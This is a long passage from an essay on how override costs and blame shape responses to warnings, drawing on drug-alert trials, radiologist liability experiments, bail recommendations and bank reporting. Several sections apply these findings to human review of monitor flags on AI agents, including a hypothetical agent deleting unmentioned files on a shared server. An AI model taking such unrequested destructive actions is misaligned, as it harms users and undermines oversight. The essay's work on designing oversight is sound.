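The same research group also tested a much smaller obstacle. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, also raise the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts. The control group saw a commercial alert that displayed a warning but required no response, while the other group saw a customised alert that required one. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Warfarin and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAID) customized alert*, the customised alert prompted the prescriber for a "reason for override".

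The request for a reason made no detectable difference. Clinicians dropped the order after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The data are consistent with anything from a 31% reduction in the odds of an inappropriate order to more than a doubling, so a small benefit is possible, but not one as large as the near hard stop's. The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much a harder obstacle adds.

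Hussain and colleagues came to a similar view when they compared alert designs across hospitals. Alerts that required a reason did not appear to be accepted more often than other pop-ups. This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, because the hospitals also differed in their patients, drugs and software, and only 22 studies had measured acceptance by searching charts. They deliberately excluded hard stops to study how prescribers behave when they are free to choose, so their finding is compatible with the near hard stop's large effect.

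A trial of antibiotic prescribing, published by Meeker and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2016, is harder to reconcile with these results, because doctors were also asked for a reason and prescribing fell. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the trial's design and a follow-up. The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and concerned patients with acute respiratory infections for which antibiotics are inappropriate, such as acute bronchitis and influenza. The researchers randomly assigned practices to one or more of three interventions, or none. In the intervention most like making a warning harder to override, software prompted doctors who were prescribing an antibiotic to write a justification, which other people could then read in the patient's record.

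Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% in the practices that required a justification, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. All the clinicians had received education about the guidelines, and prescribing had long been declining. The justification requirement therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 18-point drop.

Another intervention tried to make the right choice easier, or lower the acceptance cost, by having the software suggest treatments other than antibiotics. Prescribing fell in this group too, but not significantly more than in the control practices. This group and the one with the higher override cost ended the trial with similar prescribing rates, so the results don't show that raising the override cost works and lowering the acceptance cost doesn't.

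The third intervention affected doctors' standing through a monthly email that compared their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates. Nothing interrupted them while they were with a patient. Prescribing fell significantly more than in the control practices.

The researchers then ended the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year. Their follow-up used a statistical model that gives slightly different starting figures. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the group that had written justifications and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 8 percentage points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. In the group that had received the emails, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the rate in the control practices.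 The researchers suggest that doctors quickly notice when a prompt disappears, whereas the comparison with colleagues may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

Most of the reduction in antibiotic prescribing faded after the prompt was removed, which suggests that the demand for a justification worked as a burden or a reminder. If it had taught doctors a lasting lesson about how serious the error was, they should have kept prescribing fewer antibiotics.

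### Why a written reason worked in one trial

A typical request for a reason is a very small obstacle. The 48-minute form in the earlier example cut the reviewer's threshold from 0.10 to 0.02, but a five-second menu would cut it only to about 0.0999. A doctor who thinks a patient needs a drug will not withhold it to save five seconds, so the threshold rule predicts roughly what Strom and colleagues found for painkillers. Based on time alone, the rule would also predict little effect from requiring a sentence to justify an antibiotic, so something other than time must have made the difference there.

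One likely factor is whether other people can read and understand the reasons doctors give. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that other users often cannot see these reasons. Some doctors chose reasons that deferred to another person, who might never learn of it. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that pharmacists who do see the reasons often can't tell what they mean. In the antibiotic trial, by contrast, the doctor's own words stayed in the patient's record.

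A doctor who has a good reason for an override can easily write it down for colleagues to read, but a doctor who has none will find this embarrassing. Requiring a visible reason therefore mostly burdens the overrides that a hospital would like to discourage, unlike the flat paperwork and the blame in the threshold rule. This would explain how a sentence of text could change so many decisions, but none of the trials tested it directly, for example by letting colleagues see only some doctors' reasons.

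Doctors in the antibiotic trial also had to justify themselves only occasionally. During the follow-up year, the practices recorded 7,489 visits for these infections, or about 30 per clinician if all 248 were still taking part. A doctor who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic at a quarter of those visits would have written a justification every six or seven weeks. By contrast, 73 pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies in one American health system overrode 93,010 alerts in three months. That is nearly 1,300 each, too many for a pharmacist to write a considered justification every time. One review of a single prescription involved 89 overrides.

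The quality of the rule behind a warning also matters. Guidelines are clear that antibiotics don't help with the infections in the trial, so a doctor who tried to justify prescribing them would often fail. Many drug alerts use much cruder rules. At the nine pharmacies, the most common kind of alert warned of duplicate treatment. It appeared whenever a patient had two active prescriptions for drugs of the same class, and the software counted expired prescriptions as active unless somebody had formally discontinued them. A pharmacist who has to justify overriding an alert triggered by an expired prescription will do so every time, because the alert is wrong. Wright and colleagues likewise found that many of the reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts amounted to complaints that the alert was inaccurate.

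People's responses show how little thought they give to a routine request for a reason. The pharmacists could choose among four buttons, and for 89.4% of overrides they pressed the first in the row, "Clinician Reviewed", which doesn't explain why they overrode the alert. They could also add a comment. The 6,923 drug-interaction alerts they overrode all concerned severe or forbidden combinations, but they commented on only 78. The few comments were useful. Some explained that the patient had taken both drugs before without trouble, or that one of the prescriptions was years old.

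The reasons pharmacists select for overrides can also mislead the people who maintain the alerts. The pharmacists pressed "Inaccurate Warning" for 48 of the 93,010 overrides, or about 1 in 1,900. An administrator who relied on those reasons would conclude that the warnings were almost always accurate, even though the software was raising alerts about expired prescriptions.

The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Hussain and colleagues cite a study by Slight and colleagues, who found evidence of the promised monitoring in only 36% of cases. Some of the doctors may have monitored the patient without recording it. But Wright and colleagues point out that a promise to monitor creates an extra task after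 the alert has gone, and that the software could help by letting the doctor order the test from within the alert.

Hussain and colleagues found that doctors seemed to accept advice more often when hospitals sent certain alerts to pharmacists, who decided which ones to raise with the doctor in person. This did not make alerts harder to override. Across the studies that searched charts, doctors accepted 38.7% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice that reached them in other ways, mostly through pharmacists. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings and that doctors take advice better from a polite colleague than from a pop-up in red capital letters. The hospitals chose their own designs, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

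### From prescriptions to AI agents

A doctor who sees a drug alert is usually defending their own order, much like a user whose coding agent asks for permission to run a command. The user wants the task done and already believes the request was sensible. A reviewer at an AI company judges somebody else's work, so the pharmacists are a closer match. Reviewers would probably also form the pharmacists' habit of pressing the first button, because it depends more on repetition and a handy default than on anything medical. A company that adds a menu of reasons to its review tool should expect reviewers to choose the same one for most overrides.

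The finding that reason boxes didn't change prescribing is harder to apply to AI review. Doctors have a strong motive to resist a pointless warning, because their own patient will go without treatment if they accept it. They also know the patient's history, so they can often be confident that an alert is wrong. A reviewer of AI flags often lacks this motive and knowledge, and may accept even a flag that looks false to avoid filling in a form. Reason boxes could therefore make company reviewers too cautious, even though doctors fill them in with little thought.

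Hard stops would probably change decisions at an AI company too, though there is no reason to expect the same 44-point difference. Delays would usually do less harm, since an engineer who waits an hour to delete test data is in no danger. But some agents do urgent work, such as restoring a failed service or closing a security hole, and a hard stop would delay that work just as it delayed treatment for the four patients. The Philadelphia researchers found the delays because they looked beyond the override rate, and a company that introduces a hard stop would have to do the same.

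The antibiotic trial is the most attractive model, but it fits only some flags. It worked where the rule was clear and the prompt was rare. A few flags on AI agents meet both conditions, such as a flag raised when an agent tries to delete files on a shared server that its user never mentioned. A reviewer who lets that through ought to be able to explain why in a sentence, and a colleague can then judge whether the explanation makes sense. Most flags are based on a vaguer suspicion. If reviewers had to write a reason for each of the 999 false alarms in the earlier queue, they would write some version of "looks fine" every time, and the requirement, like the override form in that example, could discourage checking.

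There is little evidence on whether these warnings help patients. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which covers research up to the end of 2024, includes eight studies and describes the effect on patients as unproven. Melissa Baysari, who studies the design of such systems at the University of Sydney, told Australian Pharmacist in *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that there is limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve outcomes, particularly in hospitals. Hospitals have mostly measured whether doctors obey the warnings, which is easy to count. AI companies could do the same, but an agent's log records what it did after a reviewer let it continue, so a company can also check a sample of overrides for harm, such as the deletion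 of a folder that somebody needed.

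## Who is blamed when a reviewer goes against the machine?

The threshold rule used an assumed value for B, the reviewer's extra loss from overriding a flag that turns out to be correct. Researchers have measured something close to it by asking people to judge doctors who disagreed with an AI system, and economists have looked for its effects in judges' bail decisions.

Real lawsuits are still too rare to study. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has only just received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Psychiatric physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were already wary of the legal risk they would face if their own assessment differed from an AI recommendation.

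### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Each participant read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions, which differed in what an AI system had found and whether they included its error rate. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results.

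| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the story. When the AI correctly flagged the problem, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than in the version without AI. When the AI made the mistake too, blame did not clearly fall unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed anything.

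Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms removed all the extra blame for the bleed. For the cancer, blame fell by only about 6 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 130 people reading each version. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in severity. Bernstein told Brown University, in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

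A precision of 50% is high for a monitor. In the earlier queue of 1,089 flags, only about 1 in 12 was real. Colleagues who knew that figure might be even more forgiving when a reviewer dismissed a real flag, but the experiment didn't test a precision that low.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, which the same group published in *Nature Health* in 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the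 flag. Of the 142 participants given the single-reading version, 106 (75%) sided against the radiologist, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) given the two-reading version. The lower share was close to that in the first experiment when no AI was involved.

The radiologist who read the scan twice had looked at it more often and had formed an opinion before the machine could influence it. Participants may have judged this radiologist more favorably for either reason, and the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* leaves both explanations open. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* offers a third, that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. That seems less likely, since the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the machine.

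Baird argues that this kind of blame gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face unnecessary scans and worry. The experiments support the first claim only indirectly. The patient was ill in every version, so participants never judged a radiologist who accepted a false alarm. They also judged only the radiologist, so the results don't show how much they would have blamed the hospital or the company that made the AI.

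### When a doctor follows bad advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that does include blame for following a machine's mistake. The researchers asked a representative sample of US adults about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system advised either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less blame. The averages below cover the 1,356 people who passed the study's checks.

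| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had advised this dose | The AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI's advice improved the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose improved it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. People therefore blamed the doctor less for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice, and they cared more about the AI's advice than about normal medical practice.

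In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German doctors. Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 points in all three groups. When the AI advised the larger dose, accepting and rejecting its advice led to similar ratings. The two influences may roughly cancel out in this case, because a doctor who rejects unusual advice loses the AI's backing but gains the protection of normal practice.

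Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the original pattern held up among US adults, but the effect of the AI's backing was about 0.42 points, roughly a third of the earlier figure. This is a reason not to treat any single estimate of B as settled, especially while people's opinions of AI are changing quickly.

The German doctors' ratings are probably the best guide to how an AI company would judge a reviewer, because colleagues, not a jury, usually decide there whether the reviewer acted reasonably. The doctors were more lenient than the public overall, but they also rated the fictional doctor lower for rejecting standard advice.

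In the chemotherapy experiment, either dose could harm the patient equally badly. But with flags on an agent's commands, a wrong override usually does far more harm than a wrong acceptance, so the difference in blame is likely to be larger than it was for doses.

Following a machine's advice may also protect a reviewer from blame slightly less than following a colleague's would. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when someone followed advice, participants shifted more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI adviser, but only by two or three points on ratings that averaged about 36. When someone went against the advice, it made no difference whether it had come from a human or an AI.

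### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Participants in the experiments said they would blame somebody, but that doesn't establish that decision-makers anticipate the blame and change what they do. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky, where a new law created an unusually good test of this.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Albright calls not requiring money "lenient bail". During the study period, March 2011 to June 2013, officers used a fixed checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 and told the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a law made lenient bail the recommended decision for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It set no recommendation for high-risk defendants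 and did not change the scoring.

The state's recommendation of lenient bail is the opposite of a flag. It supports the choice that can visibly go wrong, as a monitor would by marking an action safe to let through. If the defendant then commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the state.

Albright contrasts two theories of how a recommendation affects judges. If it only gives them information about a defendant's risk, the law should not have changed their decisions, because they already had the risk level. If it also protects them from blame, they should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

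In the simpler test, a difference-in-differences comparison, Albright measured how much lenient bail rose among defendants covered by the recommendation and subtracted the change among high-risk defendants over the same period. This removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general shift in attitudes to jail. The remaining increase was about 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 31%. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They did before the law, but the data cover less than three months of that period.

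Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, at scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, since judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and more of the defendants just above the line had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, which economists call a difference-in-discontinuities design, leaves 6.2 points. Just above the line, only 16% of defendants got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

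The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which was previously optional, so some judges may have been responding to new information. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Crossing it changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

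As a further check, Albright examined people accused of minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Any judge could tell they were low-risk. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by 14 or 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Was it cover from blame?

Blame is a plausible explanation, but under the law judges also had to start giving a reason when they wanted to require money against the recommendation. A few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The recommendation and the requirement to give a reason were introduced together, so the 30–40% includes the effects of both, and the study does not separate them.

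Saying two words takes almost no time, but the requirement may still have mattered because these judges had to give their reasons aloud to a court officer. It seems to have mattered in the antibiotic trial too. Judges may also have taken the law as a statement of how the state wanted them to weigh unnecessary jail against the risk of crime. They would then have learned something new about how serious each error was, but nothing new about the defendant. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright explains the effect more broadly as recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". This covers blame and the spoken reason, but not judges who sincerely adopted the state's priorities.

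Whatever the mechanism, judges kept plenty of independence and still required money bail in about half of the cases in which the law recommended against it. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This is consistent with Albright's finding, which concerned bail decisions. Defendants can avoid jail by paying, so a change in bail decisions needn't change the number of people in jail by the same amount.

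Other research that Albright discusses suggests that recommendations influence decisions in their own right. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that recommendations from sentencing guidelines affected sentences even when officials had miscalculated them. Hausman found that US immigration officers released half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

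### Judges before an election

A recommendation to detain someone is the kind that most resembles a flag. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied how judges responded to such recommendations when the judges had more to lose. They used competitive partisan elections, which bring extra public attention to judges' decisions. For each quarter around an election, they compared judges who were up for re-election with judges who were not.

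Just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. A lasting change in their view of the algorithm wouldn't fade so quickly, so the timing suggests they were responding to a temporary rise in the harm a mistaken release could do to them. The number of defendants who reoffended or missed court changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that such public scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

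An election makes any release riskier for a judge, whether or not an algorithm advised against it. The study therefore doesn't isolate a penalty for contradicting the machine, although there are examples of one. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed people. Those calls came partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

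Some judges also use a score to defend a decision they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to justify harsher decisions while under public scrutiny and pressure to process cases quickly. An observer who counts how often judges agree with the algorithm could therefore overestimate its influence. Similarly, a reviewer who cites a monitor's flag when blocking an agent they already distrusted could appear to be deferring to the monitor.

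### Is the extra blame deserved?

Making an error after ignoring a good warning is arguably worse than making it with no warning. The radiologist in the experiments got the answer wrong despite having extra evidence. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate AI system that would have prevented an error. People can also be too confident in their own overrides. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that 90% of the judges in one study did worse than the algorithm when they could overrule it.

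How much blame a reviewer deserves for overriding a flag depends on the monitor's precision. Suppose a radiologist spots 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of healthy scans, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The AI flags a scan, but the radiologist sees no bleed. If half of the AI's flags are real, the chance of a bleed is 10%. If only 1 in 12 is real, the chance is about 1%. Missing a bleed is surely much more than nine times as bad as ordering another scan unnecessarily, so at 10% the radiologist ought to order another scan. At 1% the case for overriding is much stronger, though it still depends on how bad a miss would be.

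The mock jurors became more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned that half of the flags were false alarms, even though a 50% chance of a bleed is a strong reason to keep looking. They had probably assumed that the AI was nearly always right. Learning the error rate corrected that assumption, but it gave them no guidance on how cautious a radiologist should be with such a flag.

Hindsight makes it even harder to assign blame fairly. Everybody who judged the radiologist knew that the AI had been right. A reviewer might correctly override all 999 false alarms in the earlier queue and wrongly override 9 of the 90 real flags. More than 99% of those overrides would be correct, but investigators who started from damaged systems would find only the nine mistakes. Some of the nine may deserve criticism, for example if the reviewer never opened the case. To tell which, investigators would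 need to know what the reviewer could see at the time and how the other flags turned out.

### Blaming the result or blaming the method

Organisations can hold people accountable for how a decision turned out or for how they made it, which psychologists call outcome accountability and process accountability. Under outcome accountability, a reviewer who fears blame for misses can stay safe by accepting every flag. A reviewer who is accountable for the process stays safe by examining each flag properly, and can then override it without fear.

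In the threshold model, a reviewer who faces blame equivalent to 10 hours of work for any miss would spend at most about 27 minutes on the earlier check, which finds 70% of real problems. The limit is that low because the reviewer would still be blamed for problems the check missed. If the company blamed the reviewer only for misses that nobody checked, the limit would rise to about 42 minutes. If the check takes half an hour, the reviewer would accept the flag without checking under the first policy and investigate under the second.

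The radiologists who read the scan twice benefited from something like the second policy. Participants in that experiment forgave a wrong answer more readily when the method looked careful. The experiment didn't address whether radiologists would examine scans more carefully in response.

Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the research on accountability with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A reviewer whose manager complains only about misses knows what the manager wants, and can provide it without thinking much about the evidence.

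*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reports that experiments have generally favoured process accountability, but it also identifies blind spots in that research. One danger in flag review is that a required check becomes a formality. A reviewer can open a transcript, scroll to the end without reading it and record that they have read it. A radiologist could do much the same with a second reading.

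Findings on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of looking for evidence, are similarly mixed. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine didn't point it out, from errors of commission, where they follow a mistaken instruction despite evidence against it. Accepting a false flag that the case file contradicts is an error of commission. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

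Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only after the main analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Still, the study suggests that a company's new policy on blame may not change the habits of experienced reviewers.

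### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, though they had little power to control it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

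People can also avoid some blame by delegating to a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports an experiment at a German university in which participants could do a task themselves or delegate it, and other participants then decided how much to reward them. When the result was bad, those who had delegated to a machine fared better than those who had done the task themselves. Delegating to another person didn't have this benefit. However, participants delegated to machines and to humans about equally often, so avoiding blame doesn't seem to have been their main motive.

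The two ideas are compatible, because the participants who delegated had given up the decision. A reviewer of flags keeps the final say, at least on paper, and so is much less able to shift blame to the machine after an override. How much control reviewers really have varies. A reviewer who had an hour and a complete record, and let an obviously destructive command through, deserves much of the blame, while one who had 20 seconds, a queue of a thousand flags and no way to learn who owned the folder is much closer to Elish's description.

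The two overrides would look the same in a log that recorded only the reviewer's name and the time of the decision. The company could tell them apart by also recording how many flags were waiting, how long the reviewer had, and what the case file contained.

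## What happens when only missed threats are punished?

US authorities can fine a bank that fails to report money laundering, but they do not fine it for reporting an innocent customer. The bank's software flags transactions that look unusual. For each flag, an analyst either overrides it by closing the alert or accepts it by sending a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports for investigators. Social media companies face similar one-sided penalties, and AI companies may be starting to face them when their monitors flag users who talk about violence.

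### Why higher fines can catch fewer launderers

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how such fines affect the information that reaches investigators. A bank handles a transfer that is either legal or laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer and learn whether it looks suspicious, although this signal is sometimes wrong. It then chooses whether to file a report. The authorities know only whether the bank filed one, and they decide how hard to investigate. If they prove laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

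The bank gains nothing directly from catching criminals, so it files a report whenever

chance of laundering × chance that the authorities discover it × fine > cost of filing

This is the earlier threshold rule applied to a reviewer who ignores the harm that either kind of error does to other people. The bank's only reason not to file a report is the work involved, which FinCEN estimated at half an hour to three hours of a compliance officer's time. That is tiny compared with a fine of millions of dollars.

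In an example with invented numbers, a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Monitoring marks 90% of the laundering and 10% of the legal transfers as suspicious. That makes 1,080 suspicious transfers, of which 90 (8.3%) are laundering, and 8,920 others, of which 10 (0.1%) are laundering. The authorities can carry out the equivalent of 892 full investigations. In the model, their best strategy is to investigate each transfer with effort proportional to the chance that it is laundering.

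| What the bank reports | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 9 |
| Suspicious transfers only | 1,080 | 8.3% | 67 |
| Every transfer | 10,000 | 1% | 9 |

When the bank reports only the 1,080 transfers that look suspicious, the authorities can concentrate on those and uncover about 74% of the laundering among them. When it reports all 10,000, the authorities can't tell which ones looked suspicious, so they have to spread the same effort over all of them and do no better than if the bank had told them nothing.

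Suppose a report costs the bank $100 to file, monitoring costs $5 per transfer, and the authorities discover 1% of unreported laundering. A fine below about $176,000 doesn't make careful monitoring worthwhile. If the fine is above about $8.9 million, the bank does best to report even transfers that look innocent, because a tiny chance of such a large fine outweighs the $100 filing cost. As fines increase, the number of successful prosecutions therefore rises and then falls. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue falling once tax rates are too high. Very high fines are worse for society than no fines, since the bank still pays for all the monitoring and filing.

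The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The authorities investigate more serious crimes harder anyway, so a bank that misses one is already more likely to be fined. Raising the fine as well can push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts suggests that the USA PATRIOT Act, which strengthened the rules after the September 2001 attacks, may have been such a mistake.

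Takáts proposes three remedies: lower fines, a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks that have been reporting well, and a fee for every report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole so that banks were no poorer on average. In the terms used here, a fee raises the acceptance cost, which makes the bank consider that each weak report takes attention away from the strong ones.

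The same problem could arise inside an AI company. If reviewers escalated all 1,089 flags in the earlier example, the security team would receive the monitor's entire queue, still with 8.3% precision, and review would only have added delay. But in the bank-reporting model, authorities learn only whether a report exists, whereas a reviewer can write down how worried they are and why. Real bank reports also contain details, and investigators who can search or rank them will lose less from each extra weak report. These details help only if the people filing are candid, and a reviewer who is afraid of missing something may mark everything as urgent.

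### Did the banks cry wolf?

Takáts found some support for the model in US figures. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN worried that institutions were filing reports to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

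These are a few annual totals, and other things changed in the same years, including what investigators looked for after September 2001. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so a report that helped convict a drug trafficker might not appear in them.

The volume has kept growing. FinCEN's annual review counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, from banks and all other businesses required to file them. The best-known figures on what happens to these reports come from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that surveyed 19 financial institutions for a 2018 report. The institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median institution, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

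That 4% may understate the share of reports that were useful, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The trade group's members also have an interest in a low figure, since they would like to file fewer reports. The survey gives a reason to doubt that banks have reached the model's extreme case. Even allowing for several alerts that feed into one report, their analysts were closing most alerts without filing.

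Mistaken reports mostly harm people other than the analyst. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the US system as expensive and note that it can affect people's access to financial services and infringe their civil liberties, often in ways they can't see.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found contrary evidence in Italy. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, they compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had no inspection at the time. Inspected banks subsequently filed more reports, especially if the authorities had intervened after the inspection. If the banks were only protecting themselves, the increase should have been limited to low-quality reports, but it was not.

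A second Italian study reached a gloomier conclusion. In 2009, Italy began asking banks to judge risk themselves instead of using a fixed list of criteria, partly to reduce useless reports. Using data for 2009 to 2012, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* that false alarms had probably increased and misses had decreased. They could not observe misses, so they inferred the decrease from a theoretical model. Gara and colleagues' comparison of inspected and uninspected banks is the stronger evidence about how pressure affects reporting.

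The Italian findings are compatible with Takáts's curve, in which more pressure improves reporting until fines become excessive. Inspectors may also teach banks what to look for, which a fine doesn't do. Results also differ between countries. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues cite earlier research in which the Netherlands got fewer and better reports after a similar rule change, while the United States got more and worse ones.

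dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also point out that reports deter crime only if guilty customers are more likely to attract one than innocent customers. In the example above, the gap is 80 percentage points when the bank reports suspicious transfers and zero when it reports everything. A customer who expects a report either way has nothing extra to lose by laundering money.

### A note for every closed alert

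Analysts also came to have paperwork to do when they closed an alert. In 2006, FinCEN encouraged banks to record why they decided not to report something, but never required it. According to Money Laundering Watch, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, keeping these records became entrenched as best practice over many years. Similarly, FinCEN advised banks in 2000 to report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people gradually took this to mean they had to do a separate new review of every customer they had reported.

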